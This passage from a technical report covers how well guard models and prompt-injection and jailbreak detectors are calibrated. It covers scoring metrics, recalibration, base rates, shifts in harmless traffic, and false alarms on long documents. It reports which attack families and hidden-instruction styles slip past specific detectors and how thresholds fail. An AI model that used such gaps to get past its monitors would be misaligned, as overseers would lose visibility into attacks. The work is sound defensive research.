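Another option is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and use the share of "attack" answers as the score. Sixteen calls cost sixteen times as much as one and give a score in steps of about 0.06. The extra calls may also add little. When Na reran a reasoning guard on the same text, two runs gave the same verdict 97.5% of the time, so most items would score exactly 0 or 1. The share measures how consistently the model answers, so an item can score 0 or 1 even when the model is wrong about it.

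An operator can also run a small open guard model alongside the hosted one, taking the score from the open model and the class and evidence span from the hosted model. The two may disagree, so the log should record which model supplied each field. If none of this is practical, the operator can leave the score field empty. Jawad and colleagues' CRISP method still offers some control over a yes-or-no guard by searching for a prompt that keeps the rate of missed attacks below a chosen limit.

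### Measuring calibration

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts items into bins by score, often ten or fifteen of equal width. In each bin $b$, the tester compares the mean score $\bar{s}_b$ with the share of attacks $\bar{y}_b$, and weights the gap by the number of items $n_b$ out of a total of $N$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b \right|$$

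The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless item:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

A third measure, log loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome. Confident mistakes increase it the most.

Suppose a guard model gives 100 emails a score of 0.95 each, and reviewers find that 70 of them are attacks. The table compares the model's score with a corrected score of 0.70.

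| Measure | All scored 0.95 | All scored 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Log loss | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The correction removes the whole calibration error, but the Brier score stays at 0.21 because the guard model still doesn't separate the 70 attacks from the 30 harmless emails. ECE alone doesn't show this problem. A guard model that gave every email the overall attack rate would have an ECE of 0 but be useless for telling attacks from harmless emails.

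Studies also calculate ECE in two ways. The formula above compares scores with the share of items that are attacks, which is the right version for a risk score. Liu and colleagues bin items by confidence in the chosen label and compare that confidence with accuracy, which can hide errors that cancel out. For example, suppose 100 items score 0.9 and all are attacks, while another 100 score 0.1 and 20 are attacks. The guard model is 90% confident in every label and 180 of its 200 labels are correct, so its ECE by confidence is 0. By the formula above, its ECE is 0.10, because the scores understate the risk by 0.10 in both groups.

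Averages can hide missed attacks too. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 on 778 harmless documents and 60 scams and pieces of misinformation he had inserted into documents. The ECE was 0.062 overall and 0.907 on the attacks alone. The second figure means that the attacks scored only 0.093 on average, which is alarming, but strictly it measures detection rather than calibration. About 7% of the items were attacks, so a guard model that scored every item 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated and still have an error of 0.93 on the attacks.

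Biswas also reports that whenever detectors miss an attack, their scores indicate near certainty that the input is benign. This mostly follows from his thresholds, which were all 0.028 or lower, so any missed attack had to score below that.

However, another of his tests does provide good evidence of miscalibration. He hid 150 instructions that changed the agent's behaviour without adding harmful content, such as an order to translate its answer. Prompt Guard 2 scored 104 of them below 0.004, along with about 665 harmless documents. So roughly 14% of the items with a stated risk below 0.4% were attacks. The exact share depends on the mix of items in the test, but rounding error can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

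### Four ways to correct a score

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax. For a guard model with two labels, this is equivalent to

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. In the example, the logit of 0.95 is 2.94 and the logit of 0.70 is 0.85, so the team needs a $T$ of 2.94/0.85, or about 3.5. In practice, it would choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on a whole set of labelled items.

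A hundred items don't determine $T$ very precisely. If 70 of 100 are attacks, the true share could plausibly be from 61% to 79%, which puts $T$ between about 6.6 and 2.2.

Temperature scaling also treats both ends of the scale alike. A $T$ of 3.5 moves 0.95 down to 0.70, but it also moves 0.05 up to 0.30, even if the low scores were right to begin with. Platt scaling avoids this by fitting two numbers, a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

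$$s' = \sigma\!\left(a \operatorname{logit}(s) + b\right)$$

Suppose the score of 0.05 is already calibrated, so 5% of the items that receive it are attacks. A slope of 0.64 and an offset of −1.05 then correct the high score without changing the low one.

| Raw score | Temperature 3.5 | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
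| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The bottom rows matter most for an agent that mostly reads harmless email. After temperature scaling, an ordinary newsletter with a raw score of 0.01 would appear to have a one in five chance of being an attack.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, instead of a smooth curve. If 24 of 40 items scored 0.80 are attacks (60%) but only 20 of 40 items scored 0.85 are (50%), the method merges the two groups and gives both a score of 0.55. It can correct an error of almost any shape as long as higher scores generally mean more attacks. But it needs far more data than fitting a smooth curve, and it creates ties, which limit where an operator can put a threshold.

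Contextual calibration needs no labelled items. The developer gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, to see which label it favours. The method then divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, considers a single space 90.5% safe and so 9.5% unsafe. For an item with a raw score of 0.30, the correction gives

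$$\frac{0.30/0.095}{0.30/0.095 + 0.70/0.905} \approx 0.80$$

This is a large change to base on one empty message. "Safe" is a reasonable label for a blank input, so a guard model's answer may not reveal a bias.

| Method | What it fits | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one number | about a hundred labelled items or more, from the same kind of traffic |
| Platt scaling | two numbers | a few hundred labelled items, with plenty of both attacks and harmless ones |
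| Isotonic regression | a series of steps | preferably a thousand labelled items or more |
| Contextual calibration | the model's preference on an empty input | no labels, but access to the guard's prompt and its token probabilities |

The sizes are rules of thumb. Whatever the method, the team should measure the result on items that it did not use for fitting.

None of these methods makes a guard model better at telling attacks from harmless items. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive slope) keep all items in the same order, so they can't raise recall at a given FPR. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that several detectors ranked attacks well overall but performed poorly under strict limits on false positives, and suggests poor calibration as the cause. Poor calibration would explain the problem if the operator had reused a threshold set on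 other data. If the operator sets the threshold on the same data, the more likely cause is that a few harmless items have some of the highest scores, and calibration won't lower their rank.

When a reasoning guard gives thousands of items a score of exactly 1, calibration can't separate them either, because any correction gives them all the same new score. Na's own guard, a classifier that skips the reasoning, produced intermediate scores, and temperature scaling with a single temperature reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

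### What guard models have achieved since 2024

Liu and colleagues published the first broad study of guard model calibration in October 2024, covering nine models and twelve datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Most of the models were overconfident, and many of their predictions had a confidence above 90%.

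Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard still classified them well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. An operator who saw only the F1 score would have had no reason to distrust WildGuard's scores.

The corrections improved calibration less than one might hope. The table shows the average ECE on prompt classification for the six guard models that support it. It includes batch calibration, which resembles contextual calibration but estimates the model's bias toward particular labels from a batch of unlabelled items.

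| Guard model | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

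Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. Their averages need careful reading because two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, so any method that raises all scores looks like an improvement on them. WildGuard rates a single space 99.5% safe. Contextual calibration uses that rating as its baseline, so it multiplies the odds of harm by about 200 and turns a raw score of 0.05 into about 0.91. WildGuard's ECE fell to almost zero on the two harmful datasets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe.

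This comparison put temperature scaling at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and used it on every other dataset. On one prompt dataset, the XSTest temperature lowered Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a temperature fitted on 100 items of the same kind as the test items lowered it to 19.9%. An operator would probably gain more from labelling a hundred of the agent's own emails than from trying a more sophisticated method.

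Newer guard models are not consistently better than older ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured thirteen of them on seven datasets. The table shows six.

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
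| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

In this study, Llama Guard 4 is less well calibrated than its predecessor. Its log loss is also more than twice that of any other model tested, which suggests that it makes mistakes with extreme confidence. The datasets differ from those used in 2024, so WildGuard's lower ECE doesn't mean that it has improved.

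Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, the best of the thirteen on all three measures, by changing how the model computes its score. The model estimates the log-likelihood of the text under the assumption that it is unsafe, then under the assumption that it is safe, and the score is the sigmoid of the difference. This calculation assumes that half of all items are unsafe, which is rarely true of an agent's inputs. The model's ECE also varies widely across the seven datasets, from 0.019 to 0.160. All seven test for harmful content, so an operator concerned about prompt injection still has to measure that separately.

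### ProbGuard trains on estimated probabilities

A guard model usually learns from labels of 0 or 1, even when the true answer is uncertain. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model on probabilities instead. The model monitors another language model's reply from its first few tokens and estimates the probability that the finished reply will be unsafe. This differs from the probability that an item is an attack. In the supplier case, the closest equivalent is the probability that the agent obeys the email.

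To create a training target, Huang and colleagues stop a reply after 5 to 15 tokens and let the model continue from there 16 times, with some randomness. If 4 of the 16 finished responses are unsafe, the target $c$ is 0.25. ProbGuard then learns to output an estimate $\hat{c}$ that minimises the log loss against this target:

$$L = -\left[c \ln \hat{c} + (1-c)\ln(1-\hat{c})\right]$$

The loss is lowest when the estimate equals the target, so training doesn't reward ProbGuard for being more certain than the samples justify. Its input is the user's prompt and the 50 most likely tokens at each step with their probabilities, so an operator can't use it if their provider hides token probabilities.

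Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard with three language models on three datasets, after the first ten tokens of each reply. Its average Brier score was 0.029 and its average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.142 and 0.131 for the best of 13 alternatives. It had the lowest Brier score in all nine tests and the lowest ECE in eight. In the ninth, on one dataset with Llama 3, a method called ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE, 0.094 against 0.099.

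These Brier scores are not comparable with those in the previous table, because Huang and colleagues measured the distance from each prediction to an estimated probability rather than to an outcome of 0 or 1. If the prediction and the estimated probability are both 0.5, their Brier score is 0, whereas the usual version gives 0.25. Most of the alternatives were also at a disadvantage, because their developers built them to judge the text so far rather than to forecast the rest.

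The targets depend on a judge model, CalibEval, which Huang and colleagues trained to decide whether each finished response is unsafe. On one test set, CalibEval caught 94.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 5.8% of safe ones. If those rates held everywhere, the target would average 0.06 for a reply certain to turn out safe and 0.94 for one certain to turn out unsafe. The Brier scores and ECE don't measure these errors, because CalibEval also supplied the labels used to compute them.

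Other automated judges do worse. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compared three with human labels and found that they overestimated danger by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, mainly because they marked safe refusals as dangerous. A team copying ProbGuard's approach should have people label a few hundred of the finished responses and use those labels to correct the targets before training.

A separate test by Huang and colleagues gives ProbGuard some independent support. The test used six kinds of jailbreak, with GPT-5 as the judge. Stopping replies that ProbGuard rated as risky reduced the average jailbreak success rate from 53.8% to 0.8% on one set of harmful requests and from 37.8% to 0.7% on another. This is evidence that ProbGuard separates risky replies from safe ones, but it doesn't show that an estimate of 0.25 corresponds to a one-in-four risk.

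In the study, written numbers had a lower Brier score in all nine tests than P(True), a method that reads the model's confidence from its token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues found the opposite, but they measured recall at a strict FPR, where tied scores cause the most problems. Written numbers may be acceptable for a rough estimate of risk but a poor basis for a strict threshold.

### Calibrating the threat class

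Liu and colleagues, Lek and colleagues, and Biswas tested only the choice between safe and unsafe, so an operator who wants a probability for each threat class will have to check those probabilities with little help from published results.

Such a probability can mean two things. One is the chance that an item belongs to the class, given that it is an attack. The other is the chance that it belongs to the class at all. Multiplying the first by the risk score gives the second:

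$$P(\text{class}) = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{class} \mid \text{attack})$$

If the supplier's email has a risk score of 0.93 and a 70% chance of being exfiltration given that it is an attack, its overall chance of being exfiltration is 0.93 × 0.70, or about 65%. With independent labels, the class probabilities can add up to more than the risk score, because one email can belong to several classes.

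A team checks the overall probability against the labels of all screened items, and the conditional probability against only the items that reviewers have confirmed as attacks. It needs both checks because an error in the risk score can cancel out an error in the conditional probability. For example, suppose the guard model gives each of the same 100 emails, which all scored 0.95, a 60% chance of exfiltration if it is an attack. The overall probability of exfiltration is then 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. If reviewers find 70 attacks, 57 of them exfiltration, the overall probability matches the labels. But the risk score was too high, since only 70% of the emails were attacks, and the conditional probability was too low, since it should have been 81%. An analyst who applied the 60% to the 70 confirmed attacks would expect 42 cases of exfiltration instead of 57.

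Rare classes make these checks difficult. Suppose a team has 1,000 confirmed attacks, and the guard model gave only 12 of them a probability of about 0.8 for malware. If 6 of the 12 are malware, the observed rate is 50%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Dividing these 12 into ten bins would leave about one in each. An average over all classes wouldn't show the problem, because the common classes would dominate the average.

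The usual solution is to let a rare class borrow from the others. In its simplest form, the team mixes the class's own rate with the rate for all classes together:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{x + m\,r}{n + m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items at that score, $x$ is the number that belong to the class, $r$ is the pooled rate, and $m$ is how many items' worth of weight the pooled rate gets. With $r = 0.72$ and $m = 20$, the results are:

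| Class | Correct at a score near 0.8 | Own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 300 of 400 | 75% | 75% |
| Malware | 6 of 12 | 50% | 64% |

The common class keeps its own rate, while the rare one is pulled towards the pooled rate until it has enough data. A hierarchical model does the same thing but estimates $m$ from how much the classes differ. It can also include Platt scaling, with one slope for all classes and a separate offset for each. The offsets of rare classes are then held close to the average. If the classes form a tree, the estimate for a rare subtype such as delivered malware can use data from malware in general before data from unrelated attacks.

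Borrowing across classes assumes that they behave alike. Malware may behave differently because the evidence for it is often in a file rather than in the wording of a message, and 12 examples are too few to tell whether it does. The team should log the number of examples behind each estimate. Below some minimum, it is more honest to report the class without a probability.

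## How base rates, new traffic and long inputs change what a score means

Calibration holds only for traffic that resembles the items used to fit it. An office agent's traffic may contain a smaller share of attacks than the calibration set, different kinds of harmless messages, or much longer documents. Each of these differences changes what a score of 0.90 means, but only the first is simple to correct.

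### Correcting a score for a new base rate

The base rate is the share of attacks among all the items a guard model screens. Test sets are often about half attacks, because testers need plenty of both attacks and harmless items, while real traffic usually contains far fewer attacks. Suppose a team calibrates a guard model on a balanced set, so that 90% of the items scored 0.90 are attacks, and then uses it on a mailbox where one email in 1,000 is an attack.

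Bayes' rule gives the probability that an item with score $s$ is an attack:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{attack})\,P(\text{attack})}{P(s)}$$

The probability that the item is harmless has the same denominator, so dividing the first by the second removes it:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid s)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{attack})}{P(s \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

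The left side is the odds of an attack once the score is known, and the last fraction is the odds beforehand. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an attack is to get this score than a harmless item is.

In the balanced set, the prior odds are 1 to 1. A probability of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 9. In the mailbox, the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 9 gives an email scored 0.90 odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

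| Score calibrated on a balanced set | 1 in 10 is an attack | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

With $\pi$ for the base rate, the same correction in logits is

$$\operatorname{logit}(s') = \operatorname{logit}(s) + \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

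This is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an offset (here −6.9) that depends only on the two base rates, so a team can apply it without labelling a new set of attacks. It also suits guard models with a built-in base rate, such as LLaDA-Guard, whose score is calculated as if half of all items were unsafe.

The correction assumes that only the share of attacks changes. Attacks in the mailbox must get the same spread of scores as attacks in the test set, and harmless emails must get the same spread as harmless emails in the test set. If attackers switch to a style that the guard model scores low, the likelihood ratio is no longer 9 and the corrected score is wrong. For example, Prompt Guard 2 gave very low scores to most of the hidden instructions in Biswas's test. The attacks that a guard model misses can succeed about as often as those it catches. For two production detectors, Biswas found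 that 39% to 44% of the missed attacks succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught ones.

In 1999, Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument about intrusion detection, which means monitoring computer systems for break-ins. He argued that break-ins are so rare among the events the software examines that its false positive rate (FPR) limits its usefulness more than its ability to recognise break-ins does. The same arithmetic applies to the mailbox, where even a guard model that catches every attack needs an FPR of about 0.1% for half of its flags to be real attacks.

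### PIDS-Bench tests harmless prompts that look like attacks

The odds form of Bayes' rule also works for a flag. Attacks trigger a flag at a rate equal to the recall and harmless items at a rate equal to the FPR, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is recall divided by FPR:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{FPR}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned two language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, to detect prompt injections. In *PIDS-Bench*, they calculated how each detector's precision falls as attacks become rarer.

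| Harmless items to attacks | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99:1 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 999:1 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

A flag from the DeBERTa detector multiplies the odds of an attack by about 75 in every row. This is strong evidence, but when benign inputs outnumber attacks 999 to 1, about 13 of every 14 flags are still false alarms. The same detector has an F1 score of 0.988 on the benchmark's ordinary test set, where about half the items are attacks.

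These figures assume ordinary harmless prompts, of which the detector flags only about 1%. PIDS-Bench was designed mainly to find out what happens with harder ones. It has an ordinary test set of 3,918 prompts and five stress sets:

| Stress set | Items | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard harmless prompts | 1,472 | harmless text about security, system prompts or model behaviour |
| Obfuscated attacks | 405 | attacks with swapped, lookalike or invisible characters |
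| Attack types | 2,297 | six types of injection, to show whether recall differs |
| New domains | 2,000 | medical, legal, financial and code text, half of it attacks |
| New formats | 1,998 | prompts wrapped in JSON, padded with other text or given an official-looking prefix |

Of the 1,472 hard harmless prompts, Shire and Kim selected 872 by topic from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. A second person relabelled a sample of 200 without seeing the original labels, and 199 of the new labels matched the originals on whether the prompt was harmless.

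They tested seven guard models. Three were their own: the two fine-tuned detectors and a simple linear classifier based on word frequencies. The other four were products, which they ran at default settings without further training.

| Guard model | F1, ordinary test | FPR, public hard prompts | FPR, written hard prompts | FPR, new formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.966 | 46% | 33% | 79% |
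| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46% | 48% | 78% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31% | 48% | 81% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 0.904 | 8% | 41% | 45% |
| deepset's detector | 0.804 | 83% | 77% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10% | 22% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 24% | 10% | 22% |

The three detectors with the best F1 scores flag 31% to 46% of the public hard prompts. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard raise fewer false alarms, but they catch only 37% and 42% of the attacks in the ordinary test, respectively. Prompt Guard 2's low catch rate may partly reflect its narrower definition of an attack, because the benchmark includes injections that never explicitly override earlier instructions.

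The DeBERTa detector had a false positive rate of 72% when harmless prompts were wrapped in JSON and 92% when they had an official-looking prefix. These rates are higher than they would be in practice because the prompts come from the hard set, but formatting still matters for agents because their tools often return JSON.

Shire and Kim then looked for a threshold that gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set and an FPR of at most 10% on the public hard prompts. None of their own three detectors had such a threshold. With the F1 requirement met, the lowest average FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the linear classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT. They trained the two neural detectors five times each, and no run got the FPR down to 10%.

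This result depends on the F1 requirement. When Shire and Kim chose DistilBERT's threshold using the labels of the hard prompts, it could flag as few as 5% of them while catching 79% of attacks. Some operators would accept that trade. ProtectAI's detector, at its default threshold, also comes fairly close to both targets, with an F1 score of 0.904 and an FPR of 8% on the public prompts. The two targets conflict for these three detectors on this benchmark, but another guard model might meet both.

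The stress sets also don't predict an ordinary company's FPR. They matter most where harmless traffic resembles them, such as a security team's mailbox. If all the harmless items there were like the public hard prompts, the DeBERTa detector's precision at 999:1 would be about 0.3% instead of 7%.

### Why recalibration cannot repair a poor ranking

One harmless request in PIDS-Bench asks for help writing a system prompt that resists attempts to change the assistant's role. The linear classifier scored it 0.85. If a real attack scored 0.80, correcting for a base rate of one attack in 1,000 would lower the two scores to 0.6% and 0.4%. These are more realistic, but the harmless request still scores higher, so any threshold that catches the attack also flags the request.

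Temperature scaling also keeps scores in the same order. Shire and Kim found that it cut the DeBERTa detector's expected calibration error from 1.1% to 0.5% on data like the training set, while the detector's FPR on the hard prompts stayed at 38.3%. The FPR could not change at a threshold of 0.5, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. The distribution of scores is better evidence of the problem, because in one training run the detector gave 32% of the hard harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or higher. Raising the threshold slightly would not stop it from flagging those prompts.

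Changing the order requires a different model, different training data or more context, such as the user's request. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training set and retrained the two neural detectors.

| Hard harmless prompts | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
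| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The training nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts like the added examples but barely reduced them on other prompts. If the team had tested only on the written prompts, it would have thought the problem was solved. Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference. Shire and Kim did not try adding harmless prompts from the public collections. Doing so seems the obvious next step for an operator with access to real traffic.

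Phrasing explains part of the remaining problem. The DeBERTa detector flagged 59% of public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role or run a script, compared with 25% of those that didn't. Agents read many harmless instructions, so phrasing alone is a poor sign of an attack.

### When the harmless traffic changes

Even a detector that ranks attacks well needs a threshold, and a threshold set on one kind of harmless text may not suit another. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured this for jailbreak detectors. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. AUROC does not show where to set the threshold.

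Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors with each of four open chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna). Four of the detectors read a language model's internal signals while it processes a prompt. The fifth measures perplexity, which is how unexpected the text is to a language model. For each combination of detector and model, they chose the threshold that flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied that threshold to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of what real users typed.

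| Detector | Lowest FPR among the four chat models | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 30.4% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% | 19.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2% | 17.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% | 9.8% |

The target false positive rate (FPR) was 5% throughout. With only 200 prompts, a rate of up to about 9% could be due to chance, but most of the combinations were above that. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. A larger sample of curated prompts would probably not have helped much, because setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than setting it on Dolly.

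Harmless prompts from real users get higher scores than harmless prompts from Dolly, and the base-rate correction can't fix this because it only adjusts for a change in the share of attacks. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brings the FPR back near 5% but makes the detectors miss more attacks. The linear probe's average detection rate on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%, and GradSafe's on Llama 3 fell from 85.6% to 64.6%. The earlier rates had depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than intended.

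Detection rates also differ widely between kinds of attack, which the average does not show. The table shows the share of each attack family that MTK detected after recalibration on ToxicChat. MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts.

| Attack family | Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | a template with an added suffix | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
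| Zulu | translation into Zulu | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| AutoDAN | automatically evolved templates | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| nanoGCG | a suffix found by automatic search | 43% | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| DrAttack | splitting a request into parts | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| IJP | jailbreaks collected from the internet | 96% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| JailJudge | a mixed collection | 55% | 88% | 55% | 51% |
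| PAIR | rewriting by another language model | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |
| TAP | rewriting by another language model | 80% | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| PAP, by GPT-3.5 | persuasion | 74% | 68% | 37% | 53% |
| PAP, by GPT-4 | persuasion | 68% | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| PAP, by Llama 2 | persuasion | 24% | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Average | | 57% | 74% | 61% | 55% |

Some families suffered badly from the new threshold. On Llama 2, the Dolly threshold had caught 93% of the nanoGCG attacks, and the new one caught 43%. (Only 42 of these attacks were available for that model, so both figures are rough.)

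A detector can rank attacks well and still miss most of them. On Llama 2, MTK scores an SAA attack higher than a harmless prompt 94% of the time but catches only 11% of SAA attacks, because their scores cluster just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them all would raise the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator might gladly accept the extra false alarms, but couldn't tell from the 94% figure that this option exists.

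A budget of 1% is more realistic for a busy system, but the detectors catch fewer attacks at that level. None of the four that read internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average with any of the chat models. The perplexity detector was among the weakest on average, but it caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, so it could be useful alongside one of the others.

On Llama 3, adding examples of the missed attacks to MTK's stored set raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other attack families from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA and reduced the average for the other families from 47% to about 10%. After any such change, a team needs to measure detection of every attack family again, including those the change did not target.

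The four chat models are from 2023 and 2024, and operators can use detectors of this kind only on models whose internals they can access. PIDS-Bench found a similar problem with thresholds in classifiers that read only text. The linear classifier flagged 25% of harmless legal documents but at most 1.2% of those in medicine, finance and code. DistilBERT caught only 44% of attacks phrased as code but nearly all attacks in the other three domains.

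Retraining can also change the best threshold. Shire and Kim trained the DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random starting point. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, while the resulting F1 scores were almost identical. A threshold of 0.5 may therefore mean something different after an update, even if the new version is just as accurate.

### Long documents accumulate false alarms

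Many guard models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a short attack can be hard to detect in a long document. A common solution is to score overlapping windows of the document and use the highest window score as the document's score. The guard model then flags a document if any window's score exceeds the threshold.

This gives a long document many chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless window has a probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold and the windows are independent, the FPR for a document with $N$ windows is

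$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, give the example of a document of about 2,000 words, which their detector DeFuse splits into 402 windows. If the guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, it flags about 98% of harmless documents of this length. Only errors accumulate across these windows, whereas a run of 40 emails with a 1% risk each adds up to a much larger real risk.

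To keep the FPR for whole documents at a chosen level $\alpha$, the rate for each window has to be

$$\alpha_{\text{window}} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/N}$$

For an FPR of 5% over 402 windows, this is about 0.013%, or one false alarm per 7,800 harmless windows.

DeFuse uses 15-word windows that advance five words at a time. Szczepaniak and colleagues measured its FPR on harmless emails cut to different lengths, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The last column shows the formula's predictions if 2% of harmless windows exceed the threshold. The 2% was chosen for this report to fit the measurements.

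| Words | Windows | Measured FPR | Predicted FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

The fit is surprisingly good, given that neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words and so are not independent. When windows tend to exceed the threshold together, the formula overstates the FPR, and the corrected level is stricter than necessary.

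The ranking hardly got worse. Among documents of 2,000 words, a random attack still scored higher than a random harmless document 99.8% of the time, and a suitable threshold would have caught 97% of the attacks without flagging any of the 500 harmless documents. But each length needs its own threshold. When Szczepaniak and colleagues set one for a 5% FPR on company emails and used it on other kinds of text cut to 100 words, the FPR stayed between 3.6% and 8.5%. On uncut documents, it rose to 46% for Wikipedia articles and 84% for government reports, which averaged 1,335 windows compared with 38 for the emails.

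A team can apply the corrected window level directly, but finding the right threshold takes a lot of harmless text. At a rate of 0.013%, even 80,000 windows would produce only about ten false alarms. It is usually easier to group documents by length and set a threshold for each group from the highest window scores of its harmless documents. The risk score also has to be adjusted for length, because a highest window score of 0.90 is much weaker evidence in a 50-page report than in a two-line message. If the team fits Platt scaling to whole documents, it can include the logarithm of the number of windows as a second input.

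### How common attacks are on the public web

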